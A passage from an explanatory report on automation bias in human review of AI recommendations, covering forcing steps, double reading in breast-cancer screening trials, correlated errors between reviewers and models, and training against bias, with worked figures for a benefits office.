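Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, telling people what a conflict implies about the system's reliability, and explaining the conflict instead of arguing for each verdict. For example, the officer's screen could say, "The income on the form is below the limit, but the income estimated from the bank statements is above it. Recommendations with this conflict have been wrong 30% of the time." An office would need to calculate that figure from its own records, and nobody has tested whether such a message helps.

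Compared with showing only the AI's verdict, the fullest display prevented about 7.2 mistaken overrides per 100 cases but let through 2.1 more of the AI's errors. It is therefore the better choice unless a missed error is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as a mistaken override. Even with the fullest display, people were right less often than the AI alone. If a display helps only because reviewers follow the model more often, an office could get more of the same benefit, at less cost, by letting the model decide those cases.

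## Requiring effort before a recommendation can be accepted

A link to the bank statement helps only if the officer opens it. A *cognitive forcing function* is an interface step that makes the reviewer think before accepting a recommendation. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to pause for a "diagnostic time-out" or explicitly rule out an alternative. Recording a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation is one cognitive forcing function, and the table lists four others.

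| Step | In the housing case | How an officer can get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice on request | The recommendation appears only when the officer clicks "show" | Click "show" at once on every claim |
| Delay | The file opens 30 seconds before the recommendation | Wait without reading |
| Checklist of evidence | The officer confirms the income, rent and household size | Tick every box |
| Written reason | The officer types why the decision is right | Paste the same sentence each time |

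### The meal experiment

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested forcing steps on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In some designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In others, participants had to ask for them, wait 30 seconds, or answer before seeing them. Each participant used two designs.

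| | No AI | AI, no forcing step | AI with a forcing step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, and nearly all the extra overrides were correct. But when the AI was wrong, people who went through these steps still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which is best.

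Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the steps also caused mistaken overrides. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages in the table imply that accuracy on the correct suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%. This estimate is rough, and the drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, then with a model that is wrong on 50 of 1,000 claims, the same changes in accuracy would lead reviewers to catch about 10 more errors but wrongly override nearly 50 more correct recommendations. A missed error would have to be about five times as harmful as a mistaken override for the steps to be worthwhile.

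Participants rated the designs with forcing steps as more complex. They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less on average, though those differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

The researchers also measured participants' *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among those above the median, forcing steps cut the rate of following wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing steps mostly help people who already like to think hard. But the gap between the groups looks modest. When the AI was wrong, the share who picked the right ingredient rose by 21 percentage points in one group and 17 in the other. The gap was clearer when the replacement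 also had to be right, with success rising from 2% to 11% among those above the median and from 3% to 6% among the rest.

### Questioning a language model's plan

A language model's output may be a long document, so a forcing step has to direct people to the part worth questioning. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review GPT-4o's work on five writing tasks. Each task came with a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

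One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered "what if" questions accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group with no forcing step. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of question matters than that asking questions helps. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, so officers' preferences are a poor guide to which forcing step an office should choose.

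Ashktorab and colleagues tested steps called "read first", "highlight" and "formulate" as a defence against language models' false statements. *Who Does What?* (2026), which classifies the roles that language models play in human decisions, cites their work as evidence that forcing steps may worsen automation bias.

### When only disagreement takes effort

Many review screens let an officer accept with one click but open a form when the officer overrides. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite as evidence of automation bias, tested the effect of this imbalance. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, though the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Everyone could accept a figure with one click. Half could also reject it with one click,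 while the other half had to type in the correct figure.

Having to type a correction lowered both the catch rate and the mistaken-override rate, so people became less ready to override any recommendation, right or wrong. Accuracy was 68% when people had to supply a correction and 66% when they did not, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

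The steady accuracy is less reassuring than it seems, because one of the three correct suggestions that counted towards the score was so confusing that about four in five people rejected it. This made mistaken overrides unusually common, so discouraging them helped accuracy more than it usually would. Typing a figure also requires finding it in the table, which may have shown some people that the AI was right. An office that introduced review mainly to catch errors should still worry about a form that leads reviewers to catch fewer of them.

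Among participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, the more sceptical half overrode more suggestions, both wrong and right, and were more accurate overall. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. But four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which favours anyone who is quick to reject, so this result isn't a good reason for an office with an accurate model to select sceptical reviewers.

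More effort also can't replace knowledge. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

### The Home Office's enforcement tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases staff should act on next and what action to consider. It applies fixed rules instead of a trained model, but the review step is similar to the benefits officer's. The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a redacted user guide, has separate lessons on accepting a recommendation, rejecting it and placing it on hold.

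The campaign group Privacy International (2025) obtained training materials and complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. According to the complaint, caseworkers who reject a recommendation must enter an explanation and make sure the tool doesn't pick up the case again for the same recommendation, but they don't have to explain an acceptance. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* adds that staff have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International report that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. Computer Weekly reported the group's argument that these "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

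The Home Office disputes that the tool makes decisions. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also said that an accepted recommendation takes effect only after staff enter the action in another system, so accepting also involves some work. The ICO accepted this account, but it was ruling on a freedom-of-information request, not on whether the screen influences caseworkers.

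Asking people why they rejected a recommendation is useful because their answers can show the tool's designers what it gets wrong. But if nobody explains acceptances, a manager can't tell a careful one from a reflexive click. This imbalance doesn't prove that caseworkers accept too many recommendations, although the emissions experiment suggests that having to explain only rejections would make them less ready to reject.

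### Asking for a reason either way

When officers must give a reason only for overriding a recommendation, accepting it takes less effort. An office can remove this imbalance by asking for a reason whichever decision the officer makes, or by asking for one in a random sample of cases. If a reason takes one minute to write and officers override 100 of every 1,000 recommendations, asking for a reason every time increases the writing time from 100 minutes to 1,000.

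| Who has to give a reason | Reasons per 1,000 cases | Writing time | Extra writing caused by overriding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officers who override | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 minute |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | None |
| Everyone, in a random tenth of cases | About 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | None |

Asking about a random sample of cases takes no more time than asking about every override, and officers can't avoid the work by accepting. The software has to choose the cases without regard to the decision. It should also ask for the reason before the officer decides, because asking afterwards mainly prompts the officer to justify a choice already made.

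The drawback is that the office loses the reasons for nine in ten overrides. If the office needs all of them, for example because the law requires them, it can also ask for reasons for acceptances, at least where an error would do the most harm.

Even when officers fill in the same form to accept or override a recommendation, overriding can take more work, because the officer may have to phone the landlord or work out the right award. Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the task, so that one group judges whether suggestions are right and another corrects the rejected ones. A benefits officer could then mark a recommendation as wrong without recalculating the claim. The researchers did not test this arrangement, and their experiment did not include written reasons for both choices.

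### Making the evidence easier to check

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, *AI & Society*, 2025) reviews 35 studies and reports that people become less complacent about wrong recommendations when they put more effort into verifying them. It also cites an earlier review which found that people are more likely to trust a system too much when its output is harder to verify. A forcing step should therefore require a check but make it as easy as possible, for example by opening the bank statement at the £1,900 deposit and asking the officer what it was for.

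The best material for checking a recommendation depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compared several kinds of support on visual pattern puzzles and on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. On the visual puzzles, people without AI scored 24.6% and those with it scored 53.5% to 60.5%. Adding written explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer did not significantly improve scores.

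On the logic questions, written explanations from ChatGPT-5 made a large difference.

| Logic questions | Answer only | Answer with ChatGPT-5's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

Here an explanation helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, which few of the displays in the previous section achieved. This is possibly because readers can check a verbal argument against the question line by line, whereas a description of a visual pattern is harder to test. Each group had only 20 people, and those who saw the explanations still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. The experiments had no forcing steps, but they suggest that making an officer read an explanation is worthwhile only if the officer can check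 it against something.

### Seconds per case and routine clicks

A 30-second delay adds more than eight hours of waiting to every 1,000 cases. In the emissions experiment, people spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. Requiring a written reason that takes a minute to write would more than double the time for a 48-second check.

Taking longer to accept a recommendation doesn't guarantee that an officer thinks more about it. If an officer ticks "I have checked the bank statement" on two hundred claims and finds nothing wrong, ticking the box soon becomes a routine part of accepting the recommendation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have limited time and mental capacity, so they may accept a model's output unchecked when a task demands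 too much. A forcing step on every claim adds to those demands. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who stop responding to warnings when they see too many.

Short experiments are unlikely to detect this. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that ten tables may have been too few to show the effects of fatigue. In an office, a step will probably work less well after six months than in its first week.

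Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially, taking the AI's uncertainty into account. An office could also replace the tick box with a question whose answer is in the file but not in the recommendation, such as the date of the latest payslip. An officer can't answer correctly out of habit, and the software can check the answer against the record. It can also log how long each step takes. If most officers complete a five-item checklist in two seconds, they aren't reading it, and the office should redesign or remove it.

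## Adding a second, independent reader

Even an officer who opens every bank statement will miss some problems. A second person can decide the same case without knowing what the first decided, which radiologists call *double reading*. If the two disagree, a third person or a panel decides, which is called *arbitration*. Double reading takes about twice as much time and helps only to the extent that the readers make different mistakes. Breast screening is the best-studied example, because many programmes used two radiologists before they tried AI.

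### Double reading in breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German procedure. Two radiologists independently read four images of each woman. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with at least one head radiologist in a *consensus conference*. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. Without AI, about 111 of every 1,000 cases went to a conference and 38 led to a recall. Screening 1,000 women therefore takes 2,000 readings, plus the time of at least three people on each of the 111 cases.

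The rule for combining the readers' answers affects which errors remain. Suppose each reader misses 20% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reader decides | 20% | 5% |
| Recall if either of two readers flags the case | 4% | 9.8% |
| A third independent reader settles disagreements | 10.4% | 0.7% |

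Recalling every woman flagged by either reader finds the most cancers but nearly doubles the false alarms. In arbitration, a third reader removes most false alarms but also dismisses some cancers that one of the first two readers had found.

### Misses that both readers share

Real readers' errors are not independent. If each reader misses a share p of the cancers, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

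p² + ρp(1−p).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With p = 0.2, the results are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Both readers miss | Share of the first reader's misses that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Two readers are more likely to miss the same tumours when those tumours are hard for anyone to see, when the readers had similar training, or when one reader has seen the other's answer. Blind reading removes only the last of these causes.

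### An AI as the first reader

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI replaces the first radiologist and the second can see the first reading. The study used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system each made first readings. Four other radiologists then reviewed every woman's images with the first reader's marks, which they could accept, dismiss or add to. Their decision was final, so there was no arbitration.

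For each second reader, the researchers randomly chose whether the first reading came from the AI or a radiologist, and whether to tell the reader which. All marks were plain boxes, so readers could not identify the source from their appearance. The researchers set the AI's threshold to find about as many cancers as the radiologists. The table gives the AI's *sensitivity*, the share of cancers it flagged, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy breasts it cleared.

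| | AI alone | AI, then second reader | Radiologist alone | Radiologist, then second reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 83.6% | 85.2% | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| Specificity | 71.5% | 79.5% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy | 74.0% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 85.0% |

The figures for the AI alone come from the paper's results section. The abstract gives 85.2%, 79.5% and 80.8% as the AI's own performance, but these match the figures for the final decisions after a second reader.

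Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first, because it raised many more false alarms and the second readers removed only some of them. Yet second readers corrected the AI more readily than they corrected colleagues. When first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI (odds ratio 2.14). Most of this advantage came from second readers dismissing the AI's false alarms.

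That may reflect how obvious some of the false alarms were rather than general scepticism about AI. Second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. The readers had also read a summary of the AI's common failures beforehand.

Second readers also corrected the first reading more often when they knew who had made it (19.1% of cases) than when they did not (13.6%). These percentages appear to be shares of all cases, including those where the first reading was right, so they don't measure how often second readers caught errors. They also seem to combine AI and human first readings, although the abstract attributes the increase to knowing that the first reader was an AI. Across the whole study, second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings, a catch rate of 48%, and changed 68 of 1,314 right ones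 to wrong ones, or 5%.

The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, but none that a radiologist had flagged. Distrust of AI can't fully explain this, because in six of the 13 cases the readers did not know the marks came from an AI. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the tumours were subtle, that false alarms had tired the readers, or that some boxes were the wrong size to draw attention.

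The two readers often missed the same cancers. In 368 readings of breasts with cancer, the first reader missed 52 cancers and the second missed 45. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 6 of the same cancers, but they missed 32, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. The second readers had seen the first reader's marks, so the correlation reflects both how hard the cancers were to detect and any influence from the first reading.

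The absolute rates do not apply to routine screening. Reweighted to a realistic cancer rate, the results imply 208 recalls per 1,000 women with the AI first and 168 with a radiologist first, several times the German rate. The readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and they may have flagged cases more freely than usual because so many of the women had cancer.

### Swedish and German screening with AI

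Two much larger studies had better results with AI, but neither simply put an AI in front of a second reader. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. The AI gave each examination a risk score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so it was not a blind, independent reader.

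The German study, PRAIM, kept two radiologists for every woman, each of whom could choose to use a viewer with two AI features. The first put a "normal" tag on examinations the AI rated clearly unsuspicious. The second, the *safety net*, applied to examinations the AI rated highly suspicious and stayed hidden while the radiologist read the images. If the radiologist judged the examination normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. The safety net is therefore a form of reviewer-first review that is used only to check normal readings.

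The table combines PRAIM's figures with those that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report for MASAI.

| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, standard | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Radiologist readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 | At least 2 | At least 2 |

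In MASAI, the AI group had 76 more cancers detected, 83 more recalls and 44% fewer readings. The difference in recalls could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers were early ones that had not spread into surrounding tissue and might never have caused harm.

A programme that drops most second readings might miss more cancers, which would then appear between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the rate of these *interval cancers* for the whole trial. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out a rise of more than about 18%, enough to meet the trial's standard for being no worse. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

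MASAI is strong evidence for the whole arrangement, but it can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of concentrating second readings on risky cases. The AI's score is also less sensitive to interval cancers. In the retrospective comparison of versions, the version from MASAI gave its top score to only 45.0% of them, compared with 87.1% of cancers found at screening. Under MASAI's rule, cancers without the top score would get a single reading.

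In PRAIM, it is possible to count how often the alert changed a decision.

| Stage of the safety net | Examinations |
| --- | --- |
| AI group | 260,739 |
| AI judged the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist read it as normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Programme recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, changing their reading in about one in 240 examinations. These changes preceded 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the other radiologist might have flagged some of them. It was also too early to know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right.

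A smaller experiment with a similar sequence had a higher acceptance rate. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed chest X-rays to 231 Turkish physicians, first without AI marks and then with them. In subtle cases of collapsed lung that physicians had first judged normal, they changed 62% of their answers to ordering a CT scan. Every AI output was correct, however, so the experiment can't show whether physicians would have rejected wrong alerts.

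The "normal" tag has the opposite risk, because radiologists see it before they read the examination. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with no AI prediction. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may reduce unnecessary recalls through automation bias. Radiologists in the AI group still found 20 cancers among tagged examinations. By one calculation, if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the programme would have needed 56.7% fewer readings, recalled 15% fewer women than standard screening and found 16.7% more cancers.

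PRAIM was not randomised, and its results depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest. Before the researchers adjusted for this, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the control group. The adjusted results held up in several checks, but MASAI is more reliable because it was randomised.

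A third study, ScreenTrustCAD, used the AI as an independent reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists did not see the AI's results, and its score alone could send a case to the consensus conference. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. But Sossavi and colleagues report that arbitration rose by 38%, and cite evidence that the panels gave the AI's flags less weight than radiologists' flags. An office that adds a model as a second reader should therefore plan for more arbitration and check whether its arbitrators dismiss the model's correct flags.

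England has begun an even larger trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

### Errors that arbitration can't correct

Arbitration begins only when the first two readers disagree. If a person and an AI both miss a disease, nobody looks again.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye to calculate how many human readings would be needed if the AI and one specialist read each photograph and a second specialist settled disagreements. Three retina specialists had labelled every photograph for three diseases without seeing the AI's answers. Using the AI this way would have taken 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per photograph, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 for two specialists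 and a human arbitrator.

The ranges below cover the different pairs of specialists.

| Disease | Sensitivity, two specialists | Sensitivity, AI and one specialist | AI false alarms corrected | AI misses corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 97.4% | 95.9–96.8% | 90–97% | 46–54% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 98.2% | 98.5–99.4% | 99.6–100% | 0–1 of 2 |
| Macular degeneration | 84.5% | 84.2–95.0% | 64–94% | 3–30% |

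An AI miss is corrected only if the first specialist flags the disease and the arbitrator agrees. Misses of macular degeneration often went uncorrected, as the specialists disagreed about borderline cases. One flagged the disease in 17.4% of photographs and another in only 7.8%. Sensitivity improved in both combinations that included the specialist with the 17.4% rate, and stayed about the same in the one that did not. An arbitrator who rarely flags anything will overturn many of an AI's correct warnings, so an office should compare arbitrators' criteria before assigning arbitrators to cases.

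The comparison somewhat favours the human pairs, because the specialists' labels helped determine the right answers. On the other hand, some of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes the AI. In a real clinic, the arbitrator might also see the earlier answers and anchor on them. Baek and colleagues recommend that each reader record an answer before seeing any other, and that answers be disclosed only when they disagree.

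### Agreement among several models

An office might instead run several models and show the reviewer all their answers. *More Isn't Always Better* tested this with 260 people who predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. After making their own prediction, they saw advice from one, three or five AI models, each right on 70% of the test cases. Decisions on the income and dating tasks were more accurate with three models than with one. For income, accuracy was 73.7% with three models and 70.6% with one. Decisions with five models were not significantly more accurate than with one on any task.

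People responded strongly to unanimity. The table covers cases where three models gave advice and most of them disagreed with the person's first answer.

| Task | Kept a right answer, all three models wrong | Kept a right answer, two of three wrong | Switched to the right answer, all three right | Switched to the right answer, two of three right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
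| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

One dissenting model made people much more likely to keep a right answer, but also less likely to correct a wrong one. Some deference to unanimous models was sensible, since they were usually right. Some participants counted the models as votes, while others wrote that they felt pressure to agree with the majority. The researchers did not assign cases to unanimous or divided panels, so part of the difference may come from the cases themselves. Cases that all three models got wrong may also have left people less sure of their own answers.

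The models had all learned from the same data, so they could share errors, as could the models behind a traffic light. An office should test a count such as "three of three models agree" on its own past cases before displaying it.

### When a second model is a poor substitute for a second person

A second model can be more accurate than a second person and still catch fewer of the first model's errors. If two readers have error rates p and q, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of cases both get wrong is pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)). As an invented example, suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims. An office could add a similar model that is also wrong on 10% of claims and whose errors correlate strongly with the first model's (ρ = 0.6). It could instead add an officer who is wrong on 20% but phones claimants, so the correlation is only 0.1.

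| Per 1,000 claims | Second model | Officer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both readers wrong, so nobody looks again | 64 | 32 |
| Readers disagree, so the claim goes to arbitration | 72 | 236 |
| Errors left if the arbitrator is right 90% of the time | 71 | 56 |
| Errors left if the arbitrator is right 80% of the time | 78 | 79 |

Adding a second officer halves the number of hidden errors but sends more than three times as many claims to arbitration. The extra work is worthwhile if the arbitrator is good, but the advantage disappears with a weaker one. In that case, the office would do better to improve arbitration before paying for a second officer.

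A second model is a particularly poor substitute for a second officer when both models read the same faulty extraction, come from the same developer or learned from similar data, or when the deciding fact is missing from the file. But a second officer may also add little if they read only the same file and can see the first decision on the screen.

A second model makes more sense when people miss things that are visible in the file, as in PRAIM, and when its errors differ from theirs. An office can measure how much the errors overlap by having both readers decide a few hundred past claims with known answers, without seeing each other's decisions, and counting the errors they share. If it can't afford a second officer for every claim, it can follow MASAI and reserve second readings for the riskiest tenth. That would take about 1,100 readings per 1,000 claims, plus arbitration, instead of 2,000.

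## Training reviewers to resist automation bias

Training officers costs less than paying a second reader for every claim. An office could teach them about their own stereotypes, about automation bias, about AI in general, or about the mistakes its own model makes. Practice on a system's actual mistakes has produced the most encouraging results, but only in very small experiments. The best-known figure, a 13% effect from a short test of unconscious bias, doesn't measure resistance to AI.

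### Screening résumés with a biased AI

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations with a simulated AI. For each job, participants saw five male candidates and had four minutes to choose three for interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was plainly unqualified, so the researchers discarded any answer that included him. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, signalled each candidate's race.

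Participants first chose without AI. In three further rounds, a tick or a cross beside each candidate showed the AI's recommendation. One round was neutral, with one tick for each racial group. Another was moderately biased, at rates based on the preferences of three real language models or the reverse. In the most biased round, every tick went to candidates of one race. The researchers analysed 1,526 scenarios after exclusions.

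The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

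For high-status jobs, people therefore sided with a severely biased AI about 90% of the time. This is less extreme than it sounds, because anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. Accepting both of the AI's choices was enough to count as favouring the same race as the AI. The candidates were also equally good, so the AI's ticks were a reasonable tie-breaker for anyone who had not noticed the racial pattern.

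The experiment is still strong evidence that adding a human reviewer does not remove a model's bias. A low opinion of the AI did little to protect participants from its influence. Those who called its recommendations poor were 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White candidates than when there was no AI.

### What the 13% figure measures

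Half the participants took an *implicit association test* before screening résumés, and half took it afterwards. The test takes about five minutes and measures how quickly people sort words, faces or names into paired categories. Someone who sorts faster when "White" and "high status" share a key than when "White" and "low status" do probably associates being White with high status. Some employers use such tests in unconscious-bias training.

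According to the paper's abstract, taking the test first can make people 13% more likely to choose candidates who go against stereotypes about race and status, such as a Black candidate for a management job. In the University of Washington's press release, this became "bias dropped 13%".

The statistical support is weaker than either version suggests. Task order affected preferences for high-status and low-status jobs differently (p = 0.006 for the interaction), but no comparison between particular groups was significant. The 13% comes from trends in those comparisons. For high-status jobs, people who took the test first showed a 13.0-point higher preference for Black candidates and a 12.7-point higher preference for Hispanic candidates. For Asian candidates, the main change was a 12.6-point fall in preference for them for low-status jobs, which also goes against the stereotype but would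 mean fewer interviews for Asian applicants.

A shift away from stereotypes also does not show that people resisted the AI. The trends combine all the rounds, including those with no AI or a neutral one. When the AI favoured Black candidates for management jobs, a shift towards them would mean following the AI more closely. The press release's wording implies that participants had a bias to reduce, but they chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when working without AI.

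In their paper's appendix, Wilson and colleagues tested whether people followed the recommendations less closely if they had taken the association test first. The interaction between recommendation and task order had a p-value of 0.058. The severely biased recommendations favoured opposite races in the two kinds of job, so a change in how closely people followed them would appear in the three-way interaction between recommendation, task order and job status, which had a p-value of 0.62. The estimates for moderately biased recommendations appear to lean towards less adherence after the test, so a real effect is possible, but the experiment did not establish one. Wilson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the tests can make people more resilient to biased recommendations, so the overstatement in the press release was already in the paper.

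People's scores on the test did not help predict their decisions, and the researchers did not check whether any effect lasted beyond the session. This kind of training also has little to do with most of a benefits officer's errors. For example, an officer may hold no stereotype about a claimant and still accept a refusal that the software recommended because it wrongly counted an insurance payment as income.

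### Warnings about automation bias

In a second experiment with the flight simulator, Skitka tested warnings on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The computer aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. As before, participants knew the aid could fail, but the rest of their training differed.

| Training | Wrong directives obeyed, out of six |
| --- | --- |
| Participants can check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
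| Participants must check the aid's directives | 3.31 |
| Participants must check them, and people tend to rely too much on such aids | 2.59 |

The warned group followed about a third fewer wrong directives than the group with the usual training. The difference was 1.25 directives, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.1, calculated from the means and standard deviations and assuming groups of equal size. Skitka also reports that warned participants did significantly better than those who were only told that they must check. By the same calculation, however, that smaller difference could be due to chance, so it is unclear how much the warning added to the instruction to check.

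Warnings did not significantly reduce omission errors. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and half the participants missed at least one. This may be because a wrong directive gives people something to check at a particular moment, whereas they can notice a missing alert only by watching the instruments constantly. Similarly, a warning might lead a benefits officer to question a "refuse" recommendation but not to look for a document that the software never mentioned.

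Neither displaying the word "Verify" with every directive nor having a second crew member significantly affected either kind of error. The experiment tested people right after their training, so it can't show whether the warning would still work a month later. It also doesn't show whether warned participants disobeyed more of the aid's *correct* directives, which would mean they had only become more willing to disagree.

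Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, gave some professional aircrews explicit training on automation bias and some a prompt to verify automated information, but neither had a detectable effect on errors. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The student experiment is consistent with this, because warned participants still obeyed 43% of the wrong directives, but it also suggests that a warning can briefly reduce one kind of error.

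There is better evidence that general training against mental shortcuts has lasting effects. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people watch an instructional video or play a computer game about biases that included anchoring and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The games, which gave personal feedback and practice, reduced measured bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% at both times. But participants were not reviewing automated recommendations, and someone who has learned to avoid anchoring on a number in a questionnaire may not apply the lesson when a system recommends a refusal.

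### AI literacy courses

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

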